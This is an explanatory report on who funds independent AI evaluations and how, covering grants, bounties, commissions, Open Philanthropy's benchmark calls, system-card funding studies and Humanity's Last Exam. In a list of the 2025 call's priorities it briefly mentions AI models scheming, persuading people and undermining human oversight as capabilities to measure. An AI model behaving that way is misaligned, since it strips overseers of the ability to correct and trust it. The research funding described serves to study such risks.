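# Funding and Incentives in Independent AI Evaluation

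## Who pays for AI evaluation, and how

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by people outside the companies that build them. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, and includes the tasks, test conditions, grading and written report. A benchmark is just a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred chemistry questions with an answer key, and lets people compare models. An evaluation can also be done without a benchmark, as when a team of chemists spends three weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model and then writes up how far they got. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model, and a third-party evaluator is any organisation or researcher outside the developer that tests the model.

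Evaluations vary widely in cost. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several techniques used by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Automated question sets are the cheapest, because a second model can grade the answers against a rubric that experts wrote in advance. Most of their cost therefore comes at the start, when somebody writes the questions. In agent evaluations, the model gets tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Expert red teaming has specialists probe the model by hand, which takes expert time again for every new model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI estimates that a light automated evaluation takes one to two weeks, including reporting, and that the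 deepest evaluations take several weeks of testing.

A benchmark also becomes saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and then somebody has to pay for a harder one. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, so some benchmark builders keep a held-out set of test items that the model's developer never sees. A high score means little if the test has poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

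### Who uses the results, and why they want outsiders

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes who acts on evaluation scores. Developers use them to adjust training, and some base release decisions on the results of their own tests. Buyers cannot inspect a model's abilities directly, so they rely on scores instead. Regulators face much the same problem and rely on leaderboards, technical reports and audits. Investors and foundations fund high scorers, which makes a high score more valuable to the next developer. The press reports score changes and accidents to people who never look at a leaderboard. A popular benchmark can therefore steer research as well as measure it.

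Legislators have begun to rely on outside assessment too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Some of today's evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models on their coding and mathematics scores, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

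A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, a financial or personal tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour one result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders who see only public documents can rarely tell exactly how a test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives another reason for outside evaluation in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can examine the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, also lists confirming safety claims among the purposes of third-party assessment.

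A recent outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Still, AISI judged the science of evaluation too immature for an outside evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

Much of the most useful testing is pre-deployment evaluation, which takes place before a model's public release and needs the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. They also observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may therefore still depend on the developer for access.

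### The forms of payment

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish four ways to develop an evaluation: a government develops it, a government works with a contractor, a third party develops it on a grant, or an AI company develops it itself. Payment takes more than four forms. The table lists the usual terms, which vary by agreement.

| Form | Who picks the question | Who owns the result | When the money arrives |
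|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder sets the theme; applicant proposes the test | Usually the grantee, often with a duty to publish | Before the work, or in instalments |
| Bounty or prize | Sponsor sets the rules; contributors choose what to submit | Usually the sponsor, for accepted items | After acceptance or judging |
| Fellowship | Fellow and mentor, within the programme's field | Usually the fellow and mentor, as authors | As a stipend during the fellowship |
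| Commission | Client | Whoever the contract names, often the client | In stages, as the builder delivers |
| Fee for testing | Client and evaluator, by negotiation | The contract settles ownership and publication | On signing, on delivery, or both |
| Venture capital | The company's founders, guided by what customers will buy | The company | In funding rounds, often ahead of sales |
| Government budget | The agency, within ministers' priorities | The state, which may keep findings secret | In yearly or multi-year allocations |
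| In-kind support | Evaluator, within the limits of the access | Usually the evaluator, subject to the access terms | During the work, and not as cash |

Many grants begin with a grant call, a public request for proposals in which the funder states what it will pay for and its selection criteria. Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks of AI agents is a prominent example. Grants can be modest. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, lists a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group of 400 members, for a public dashboard of evaluation results. Because grantees receive at least part of the money before they produce results, the funder has little influence over a particular score, but it has considerable influence over who gets started and who gets renewed. Renewal is a constant worry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls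 philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient".

Some donors don't tie their money to a project. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce chooses which questions to study with that money. But the donors work for companies whose models it may test, and a reader who asks only whether a developer paid for the work would miss this 38% of its revenue.

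A bounty is a payment promised for each accepted task, question or finding, and a prize goes to the best entries in a contest. Both leave the risk with the contributor, who works first and may earn nothing. The acceptance rule determines which work is paid for, as a selection committee does for grants. If the sponsor pays only for questions that current models get wrong, contributors will look for those and neglect other useful questions. A fellowship pays for a person's time. It may have little effect on a given test, but it can determine what a young researcher learns to do and who they later work for.

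Clients, often AI developers, pay for some evaluation through commissions and fees. A client can commission a benchmark, as OpenAI did when it contracted the research group Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A client can also pay a fee to have a particular model or safeguard tested. Curi mentions the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen among the many firms that evaluate AI systems for clients.

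The largest published figures come from an arrangement of this second sort. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That money is meant to build capacity in the field, not to pay for any one test. Anthropic is funding the work directly, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better and that neither source yet exists. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Other evaluators refuse such fees. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, says it takes no funding from the leading developers.

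Venture capital is easy to overlook because it does not pay for specific evaluations. Investors buy shares in companies that sell tests, rankings or testing software, and expect to profit from later sales. The developers with the most models to test are among the most likely customers, so a start-up may plan its business around selling to them before it has billed any developer.

Government-funded evaluators don't depend on paying customers, but the state's priorities shape what they test. AISI has chosen subjects based on the potential for harm, the government's special expertise in fields such as national security, and whether others are already doing the work. It is therefore well placed to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, but has less reason to test whether a model can draft a decent tenancy agreement, which may matter more to most buyers.

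In-kind support is help other than money: free use of a model, early access, computing credits or staff time. Its monetary value is hard to estimate, and some of it can come only from the model's developer. OpenAI's "embedded assessors" programme, announced in November 2026, gives staff from four outside organisations access to some internal models and training processes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that this access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

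### What system cards reveal about the funders

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for the most advanced models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. It covers 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Of these, 68% are internal, meaning the developer ran them. That leaves roughly 166 that are not internal, or a little over two per card.

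There is little outside evaluation, and the same evaluators appear in different developers' model cards. Sometimes a developer funds an evaluator that helps test its models. The rest of the money comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

Some repetition among funders would arise by chance. If twenty funders each had an equal chance of backing each of sixty evaluations, a few would end up with six or more and a few with one or none. The study compares the actual funding pattern with what chance alone would produce, and finds the funding significantly more concentrated. This rules out luck but does not identify the cause. Evaluation of advanced models is a young and specialised field, and a handful of interested funders would produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. Whatever the cause, a change of mind at one large funder can affect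 several evaluators in the same year, and two evaluators who agree may depend on the same funder.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it is unknown which way the missing data would shift the result. Undisclosed payments from developers would make the outside layer less independent than it looks, while many small, unlisted donors would make its funding less concentrated. Developers also write the system cards, so the count omits any outside test that a developer chose not to cite. The 68% is a share of evaluations, so a quick automated run counts as much as a month of red teaming.

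The EvalEval Coalition's dashboard, which the Founders Pledge grant supports, shows nearly the opposite pattern. It gathers publicly reported benchmark scores, and of its 134,652 unique records, 92% come from third parties and 8% from developers. The two sets of results are compatible because anyone with a modest budget can run hundreds of public benchmarks on a model once it is on sale, while the tests that developers report at release are mostly their own. How independent AI evaluation looks therefore depends on which set is counted, and for decisions about whether to release a model, the system cards are the closer guide.

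### Agenda effects and bias effects

Funding can change which questions evaluators ask (an agenda effect) and which answers they report (a bias effect).

Funding can affect what gets tested even when every published score is correct. Suppose a foundation worried about biological weapons offers $2 million for tests of AI models' laboratory skills. Four teams that had planned to study errors in medical advice apply, win grants and change subject. A year later, the field has four good tests of laboratory skills and none of medical advice.

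Suppose a developer pays a firm $300,000 to measure how often a chatbot helps with fraud. The chatbot helps in 12 of 100 attempts. The firm, which hopes to win next year's contract, decides that five of those cases were borderline, doesn't count them, and reports a rate of 7%.

A second team can expose the false 7% by running the test again if it has the materials, but often it does not. On the EvalEval Coalition's dashboard, 78% of results leave at least one detail of the set-up undisclosed, which prevents an independent re-run. Repeating existing tests does not reveal the missing tests of medical advice. To notice those, somebody has to list the questions that matter and compare the list with what funders paid for.

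The safeguards for bias and agenda also differ. Transluce protects against bias by refusing funding that would give the funder editorial control, and protects its agenda by refusing funding that would forbid areas of scientific inquiry. The second rule would not have stopped the foundation in the invented case, which forbade nothing but moved four teams by paying for something else. Safeguards against bias can also miss indirect influence. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, calling on evaluators to accept no payment that depends on their findings. The fraud-testing firm would meet that condition because its fee was the same whatever it found, even though its hopes depended on the answer.

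Most published evidence about money in AI evaluation documents ties that could allow influence, but doesn't measure that influence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies sold oil or tobacco. The paper is about structure and public trust, and it identifies no altered scores. The system-card study also documents ties without measuring their influence. It found that funding is concentrated, which mainly affects the agenda, because a few funders' priorities decide much of what outsiders test. It also found that developers fund some of their own evaluators, which could introduce bias.

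The two effects can also combine. A developer that controls the scope of a test can pay for questions on which it expects to do well, and its system card will then look reassuring even if every number in it is correct. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, complained to Curi of a "performance-only view of the world", in which many evaluations never measure how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Syphard's firm sells evaluations, so it has an interest in making this criticism. But a buyer who reads only the scores on such a card cannot tell whether the developer's code-writing model is safe to use or whether nobody paid to test it for security flaws.

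## How a funder's grant criteria become benchmarks

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has issued two detailed calls for tests of AI models, the first in November 2023 and the second in early 2025. It lists its grants publicly, and British and American government testers have used some of the resulting benchmarks to test models before release. A reader can therefore trace the funding from the wording of a call to the testing of a new model.

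### The 2023 call

Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, announced the first call, for benchmarks, alongside one for research on the wider effects of language models. The benchmark call covered only agents. Open Philanthropy defined an agent as a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model picks, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the outcome back to the model. An agent might carry out the steps of identity theft rather than just explain them, as a chatbot can.

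Some experts thought at the time that agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not resolve this disagreement because most of them consisted of self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would help reduce it. High scores should make a sceptic take the risks more seriously, and low scores should reassure a worried expert.

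The funder judged proposals mainly on what it called the "three Cs". For construct validity, it preferred tasks from real professions to video games and other artificial settings. Tasks also had to be consequential, so the hardest ones should take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession at least a few hours. Scores had to rise on a continuous scale as models improved, because a benchmark that jumps from 10% to 50% in one model generation gives little warning.

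In return, the funder would accept benchmarks that were slow, expensive or hard to grade, and ones with as few as ten or twenty tasks. WebArena, an earlier test of web agents, had 812. Benchmarks with fewer tasks give less precise scores. If an agent passes 5 of 10 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly lie between 24% and 76% (a 95% confidence interval). If it passes half of 812, the range narrows to about 47% to 53%.

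Open Philanthropy would not fund better agent designs, question-and-answer tests of a bare model, or tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excluded tests of a model's values, ethics or fairness, even when the model was an agent. For example, an excellent test of whether a recruitment agent treats applicants equally would have been ineligible.

Open Philanthropy gave a task suite by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, as an example of eligible work, and disclosed in a footnote that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began. It also thanked Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto for comments on a draft, and both later led Stanford projects that the call funded. These connections do not show favouritism, since few people knew enough to advise on such a call, and the same people were well placed to build the tests.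 But advisers who may apply see the criteria early and can influence them, so a funder should name its advisers, as Open Philanthropy did.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. The seventeen grants below, whose public descriptions name the call, total $18.3 million. Some of the records, such as *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024), come from Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. One, *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's text.

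| Subject | Recipient | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and cyber operations | Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Hacking and cyber operations | New York University | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
| Hacking and cyber operations | University of Illinois | $800,000 | Good Ventures |
| Hacking and cyber operations | Straumli | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Biology research | FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Good Ventures |
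| AI research | Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
| AI research | Stanford University | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| AI research | Princeton University | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI research | Boston University | $756,396 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI research | Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Replicating and conducting science | Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Open Philanthropy |
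| Software engineering | Princeton University | $1,045,620 | Good Ventures |
| Software engineering | University of California, Berkeley | $739,866 | Good Ventures |
| Web-based office tasks | Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Open Philanthropy |
| Data science | University of Cambridge | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting | Metaculus | $532,400 | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting | Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

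About a third of this money, $6.2 million, went to grants on hacking, and another $3.9 million went to grants on AI research. The funder had also called for tests of whether agents could replace people in professions that employ a large share of workers. Only the Carnegie Mellon grant covers much ordinary office work, with web-based tasks done by managers and accountants as well as software engineers. The imbalance may reflect what researchers proposed as much as what the funder preferred, but outsiders can't tell because the rejected applications are not public.

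The grant records state a purpose and usually a project leader, but they do not name a finished benchmark. Two of the grants can still be clearly linked to one. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges Open Philanthropy's funding for its 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which an agent has to find a hidden flag. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, produced LAB-Bench, announced as a set of 2,457 questions about the practical work of biology research, such as extracting information from papers (Rodriques, 2024). For the other fifteen grants, a reader has to search the acknowledgements of later papers. Funders could make that search unnecessary by adding the benchmark's name to the grant record once it is published.

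Both teams had very probably started work on their benchmarks before they won their grants. Good Ventures lists the Stanford award under July 2024, and the Cybench paper appeared in August. It lists the FutureHouse award under March 2024, and LAB-Bench appeared in July. A funder can therefore change what the field tests by selecting among existing projects.

The funder also applied its criteria loosely. Cybench resembles what the call described, with hard tasks that test a real skill and subtasks that allow partial credit. LAB-Bench has thousands of questions and looks more like the older kind of benchmark that the funder had called inadequate, although FutureHouse designed it for agents as well as plain language models.

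### From grant to government test

By early 2025, Open Philanthropy had reported that AISI and its American counterpart used LAB-Bench, Cybench and METR's tasks in pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It presented all three as products of the 2023 call. In the current version of the page, Coefficient Giving names only LAB-Bench and Cybench in that sentence, so METR's tasks should not count as a result of the call. Cybench went from recorded award to government test in about seven months at most.

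Government testers chose these benchmarks themselves, and the funder could not impose them. But testers with only a few weeks before a release will often use existing benchmarks, some of which a private foundation had paid for. AISI's open-source library also makes reuse easier. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* lets anyone install the test and run it on a model with a few commands.

A government's use of a benchmark in an evaluation does not show that the result changed a decision. Open Philanthropy also pointed out limits of both benchmarks. Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, but does not test whether an agent can find the most valuable kind of unknown software flaw. LAB-Bench tests pieces of biology research, but not whether a model can help with a project from start to finish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench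 categories that Open Philanthropy cited.

### What changed in 2025

These shortcomings shaped the second call. Open Philanthropy now tied benchmarks to global catastrophic risk, meaning harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. It named four capability areas:

- AI research and development, because models that do it well could speed up AI progress beyond society's ability to respond.
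- Rapid adaptation to unfamiliar, hostile environments, such as a new competitive game or a cyberattack in progress.
- Abilities that help a model undermine human oversight, including scheming, persuasion and awareness of its own situation.
- Cyberoffense, preferably covering every stage of an attack.

Applicants could propose other subjects if they described a specific threat that required the capability. Biology, which had received one of the two largest grants in the table, was not among the four. Forecasting, data science and office work would have needed the same kind of argument, as would software engineering unless the applicant could present it as AI research. Those subjects had received $3.5 million of the traced money.

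The funder also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Such a test must be very hard and closely resemble the real attack. If a model fails a beginner's hacking puzzle, for example, an evaluator can fairly safely conclude that it couldn't attack a power grid, but if the model solves the puzzle, the evaluator has learned little about whether it could.

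That requirement called for harder tasks. In 2023, the hardest tasks needed to take an ordinary expert only a few hours. In 2025, Open Philanthropy said that benchmarks would probably need tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It also made a continuous scale a bonus rather than one of the top three criteria. The scientific practice it required now included held-out items and clear reporting of test conditions.

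Grants could now range from $200,000 to $5 million, again over six months to two years. They could also pay for work that produces no new benchmark, either on the science of evaluation (for example, how a model's score depends on the prompts and tools it gets) or on better access for third-party evaluators. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* explains that the scientific work is needed because current evaluations show what models can do at one point in time and do not predict what they will be able to do next.

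The new criteria also have drawbacks. Few experts can write very hard tasks and check that they can be solved, which favours well-connected teams. A test that can establish that a model poses a risk may also be dangerous to publish, because it details what a harmful act requires. And if every current model scores zero on a benchmark, evaluators can't tell which is closest to being dangerous, so the funder still wanted subtasks for weaker models.

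### The dispute over too much measuring

In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* started an argument about Open Philanthropy's priorities. It found that 68% of the $28 million the funder had granted for technical AI safety that year, or about $19 million, went to evaluation and benchmarking. The analysis, which took a few hours, covered the grants that Open Philanthropy listed under risks from advanced AI, excluding policy grants. It sorted them by subject, usually based on the grant's name, and acknowledged that there were errors. Misfiling a single $3 million grant would change the share by 11 percentage points.

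The author was more troubled by the fall in funding for technical safety work other than evaluation. Those grants came to $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, and the author projected $10.8 million for 2024, a fall of 83% in two years. The author feared that evaluations might show exactly when dangerous systems arrive without preventing anyone from building them or causing anyone to act.

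An Open Philanthropy staff member who worked on these grants agreed with most of the analysis but disputed two parts. First, they said 2024 could not fairly be compared with earlier years, because two months of the year remained and the website did not yet list some approved grants. Second, they argued that evaluations could lead to action, because people who see what a model can do, and how fast capabilities are improving, may put more effort into safeguards that take time and money.

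The missing grants weaken the 83% figure more than the 68% figure, which would change only if the unlisted grants had a different mix of subjects. But the 68% figure describes a year in which one large call, from 2023, supplied most of the evaluation money. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at the organisation, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical safety funding, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. A detailed call may suit a short-staffed funder because it settles many questions about which projects fit before anyone applies. If so, the organisation favoured benchmarks partly because they were easy to fund.

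The staff member's argument about action remains unsettled. The pre-deployment tests show that results from funded benchmarks reached governments, which the argument requires, but not that a developer added a safeguard or delayed a release because of those results.

### Grants to people who build agents

Other critics objected to who received the money. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing a software-writing agent called OpenDevin. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton software project, described building intelligent agents as a research goal. A benchmark grant to such a team might also help it build better agents, and the finished benchmark would give every other developer a target.

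The biology grant is a clearer case. FutureHouse says its mission is to build AI systems that speed up scientific discovery, and names the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as its main funder. When Rodriques announced LAB-Bench, he presented it as a way to measure progress towards automating research. Both FutureHouse and Open Philanthropy rely on the test, but a rising score is good news to FutureHouse and a possible warning to Open Philanthropy.

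Open Philanthropy had anticipated the objection that this work could speed up dangerous AI. Cotra consulted about thirty AI safety researchers, and the funder concluded that the risk was real but smaller than the benefit of better information. It excluded projects whose main purpose was to build a better agent. Some agent-building was unavoidable, because a benchmark had to come with results from at least one agent, and a poorly built agent would make the underlying model look weaker than it was. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy told applicants that most of the effort should go into measurement. In risky cases, benchmark builders could keep their benchmarks private.

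There is also a practical case for funding these grantees, because people who build agents know where agents fail and can write tests that are hard for the right reasons. However, the exclusion controls only what a team delivers, not what it learns from the work or how it later uses that knowledge. Neither side has estimated how much the grants sped anything up. A funder who shares the concern can ask applicants to declare their commercial interests in agents and can keep held-out tasks from the grantee's product team.

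### What the funder has supported since

Open Philanthropy's next large technical call, in 2025, focused on research into understanding and controlling AI rather than on benchmarks. It expected to spend roughly $40 million on this research within five months, compared with the $25 million that went to agent benchmarks. This plan partly addresses the complaint about too much measuring, although the evaluation call was open in the same year. The evaluation call has since closed, and Coefficient Giving's page on it gives no total for the resulting grants.

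Some recent evaluation grants are small. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records $37,000 for measuring how well human experts perform as a group on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Earlier comparisons were between models and individual virologists. Open Philanthropy also gave SecureBio $18,550 for a public dashboard of biology scores. The two grants total less than 2% of the FutureHouse grant, but they help readers interpret scores on existing tests.

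The grants directory Granted AI lists a Coefficient Giving call on AI governance that closed on 25 January 2026. The call covered policy research and offered funding not tied to a project to established organisations with a proven record.

### A government call on the same subject

AISI also ran a call, now closed, titled *Request for Evaluations and Agent Scaffolding: Extreme Risks from Frontier AI*. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. AISI asked for scaffolding directly, whereas Open Philanthropy had refused to fund projects that mainly improved agents. Testers have good reason to want scaffolding, because a model with poor tools may fail a task it could otherwise complete, leading them to underestimate the danger.

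In most other ways the public and private agendas were similar. Open Philanthropy took four of its 2025 research questions from an AISI list of priorities for academic partners, encouraged applicants to use AISI's testing software, and thanked Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, for comments on its draft. Shared questions and software make it easier to combine results, and a benchmark built in the right format can go straight into a government test. But a research topic that doesn't fit one funder's call probably won't fit the other's, so having two calls adds less variety than it seems to.

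### Subjects outside the calls

Few tests of fairness or environmental impact could meet the 2025 requirement of a link to global catastrophe, and the 2023 call explicitly excluded fairness. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined who does cover such subjects. It reviewed 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. Each report was scored from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it in context.

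Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, but these figures exaggerate the difference in coverage. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each subject, and a paper about bias is unlikely to score 0 on bias, while a developer's report scores 0 on everything it omits. The scale also measures detail, not the quality of the test. Still, developers clearly say little about some subjects. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One developer's employee told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

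As far as anyone can tell, Open Philanthropy's criteria did not cause this pattern. Reuel and colleagues did not study funders, and outside researchers produced detailed work on bias without support from the call, which excluded that topic. Funders are also entitled to specialise.

A funder who wants to fill these gaps needs different remedies for the seven subjects. An outsider can test for bias with a good set of prompts and ordinary access to the model, so a grant can pay for more of that work. Such a grant could be especially useful for less popular models, since third parties mostly test American models and, after those, Chinese ones. Only the developer knows how many content moderators it hired or how much electricity it used in training, so a disclosure rule would reveal more about these subjects than a grant for an outside benchmark.

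### After the grant ends

Both calls offered money for two years at most. A benchmark becomes useful to others around the time such a grant runs out, and somebody then has to test each new model, repair the software, replace leaked questions and eventually write harder ones. Suppose a university spends an $800,000 grant on building a benchmark. Testing sixteen important new models a year at $5,000 each would cost $80,000, and half an engineer's time for repairs would cost another $100,000. After the grant ended, the university would need $180,000 a year for work that yields few new papers.

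When many people run a benchmark for themselves, they can end up using different versions and scoring rules, as has happened with Cybench. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers 40 challenges and counts one as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses the version in AISI's library, which has 39 challenges, and averages three separate runs. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each challenge on any one run would score about 89% under the first rule, because it has only an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, and about 20% under the second. Both rules are legitimate, but a buyer who compares the two scores will be badly misled. A maintainer with a continuing budget could settle on one version and one rule, and run every new model the same way.

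LAB-Bench did get a successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026), announced in February 2026, nineteen months after the original. It was released by Edison Scientific, which mainly aims to automate scientific discovery and counts LAB-Bench among its earlier releases. An organisation that builds AI for science needs such a test for its own work, so it has a reason to maintain the benchmark even without a grant. A test of fraud against pensioners, for example, has no obvious backer with a similar need.

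The problem is more severe where there is less money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, all of which ran on resources with an end date. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, depended on five short-term sources of computing credit, each with its own application. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for its computing and kept control of its design, data and publication. A grant is better than company credits in this respect because the provider cannot withdraw it at will. But none of the five benchmarking projects, including Sunbird's, documented computing access beyond the current project, which they would need to test future models.

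Adan and colleagues conclude that project funding can produce good individual evaluations but is poorly suited to maintaining a permanent capacity to evaluate. Their study cannot prove this, because it covers only twelve cases and has no comparison group of permanently funded evaluators. They describe their findings as a documented pattern, not a statistical result. Still, the mechanism is plausible. Trained staff leave when their contracts end, and a team that has dissolved cannot notice that a model has become worse after an update.

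Longer funding has drawbacks too. A project grant lets a funder drop a stale benchmark or a weak team, while general support can keep both going for years and tie an evaluator more closely to a single donor. Funders can also tie the money to an AI system's deployment instead of to an evaluator. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) proposes that anyone who funds the use of an AI system should include continuous independent evaluation in the deployment budget, so that testing lasts as long as the system does, and should guarantee publication by contract before there are any findings to suppress. This would suit a government buying a benefits system better than a foundation that wants a general hacking benchmark, because such a benchmark has no deployment budget.

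An evaluation institute needs computing power as well as salaries and a long mandate. Kenya's AI Safety Institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing resources. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, the institute's researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and one of the lead institutes ran them.

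## Paying for test questions one at a time

Unlike a grant, a bounty pays only for accepted items. It suits a sponsor that needs small pieces of expertise from people it could never find and hire individually, such as someone who can translate a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script.

A bounty has a specification, a price, an acceptance test and a review. The specification describes a good question. The price may be a flat sum, a rate that rises with the length of the task, or a share of a prize pool. The acceptance test is a quick check, often automatic, that screens out most submissions. Subject experts then review the rest. Their time is expensive, so a sponsor that wants thousands of questions has a reason to rely on the automatic check.

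### How Humanity's Last Exam bought its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. Leading models already scored above 90% on older exams, so the organisers wanted one that would still distinguish between them.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), written by the two organisations and the people who wrote the questions, gives the rules and counts. Each question had to be original, unambiguous and hard to look up, and had to come with a written solution and a short answer that a computer could grade. The organisers barred open-ended questions and anything about weapons of mass destruction.

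Several leading models then attempted each question. Human reviewers saw a short-answer question only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | More than 70,000 | |
| Questions that defeated them | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | About 6,000 | 46% |
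| Final public questions | 2,500 | 42% |

The organisers also kept a private held-out set. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and was larger than the final one.

The organisers split a $500,000 prize pool, paying $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. More than three-quarters of the accepted questions won no cash, but everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, which later appeared in *Nature*. The pool works out at $200 per public question, or about $7 per attempt. Academics may value authorship more than a small chance of $500, which helps explain how the organisers got so much expert work for so little money.

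Reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them suggested improvements to each question, and in the second, organisers and trained experts chose the final set. But according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify the full solution to a question if that would take more than five minutes. A reviewer can spot a vague question in that time, but can rarely solve one that the best models get wrong.

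### Why the filter collects wrong answers

One HLE question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because the hardware produces slightly different numbers in the two steps. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) corrected the answer to exactly 100%, since the question was about the method and not the hardware. Under the original answer key, a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong, and the question would have looked hard.

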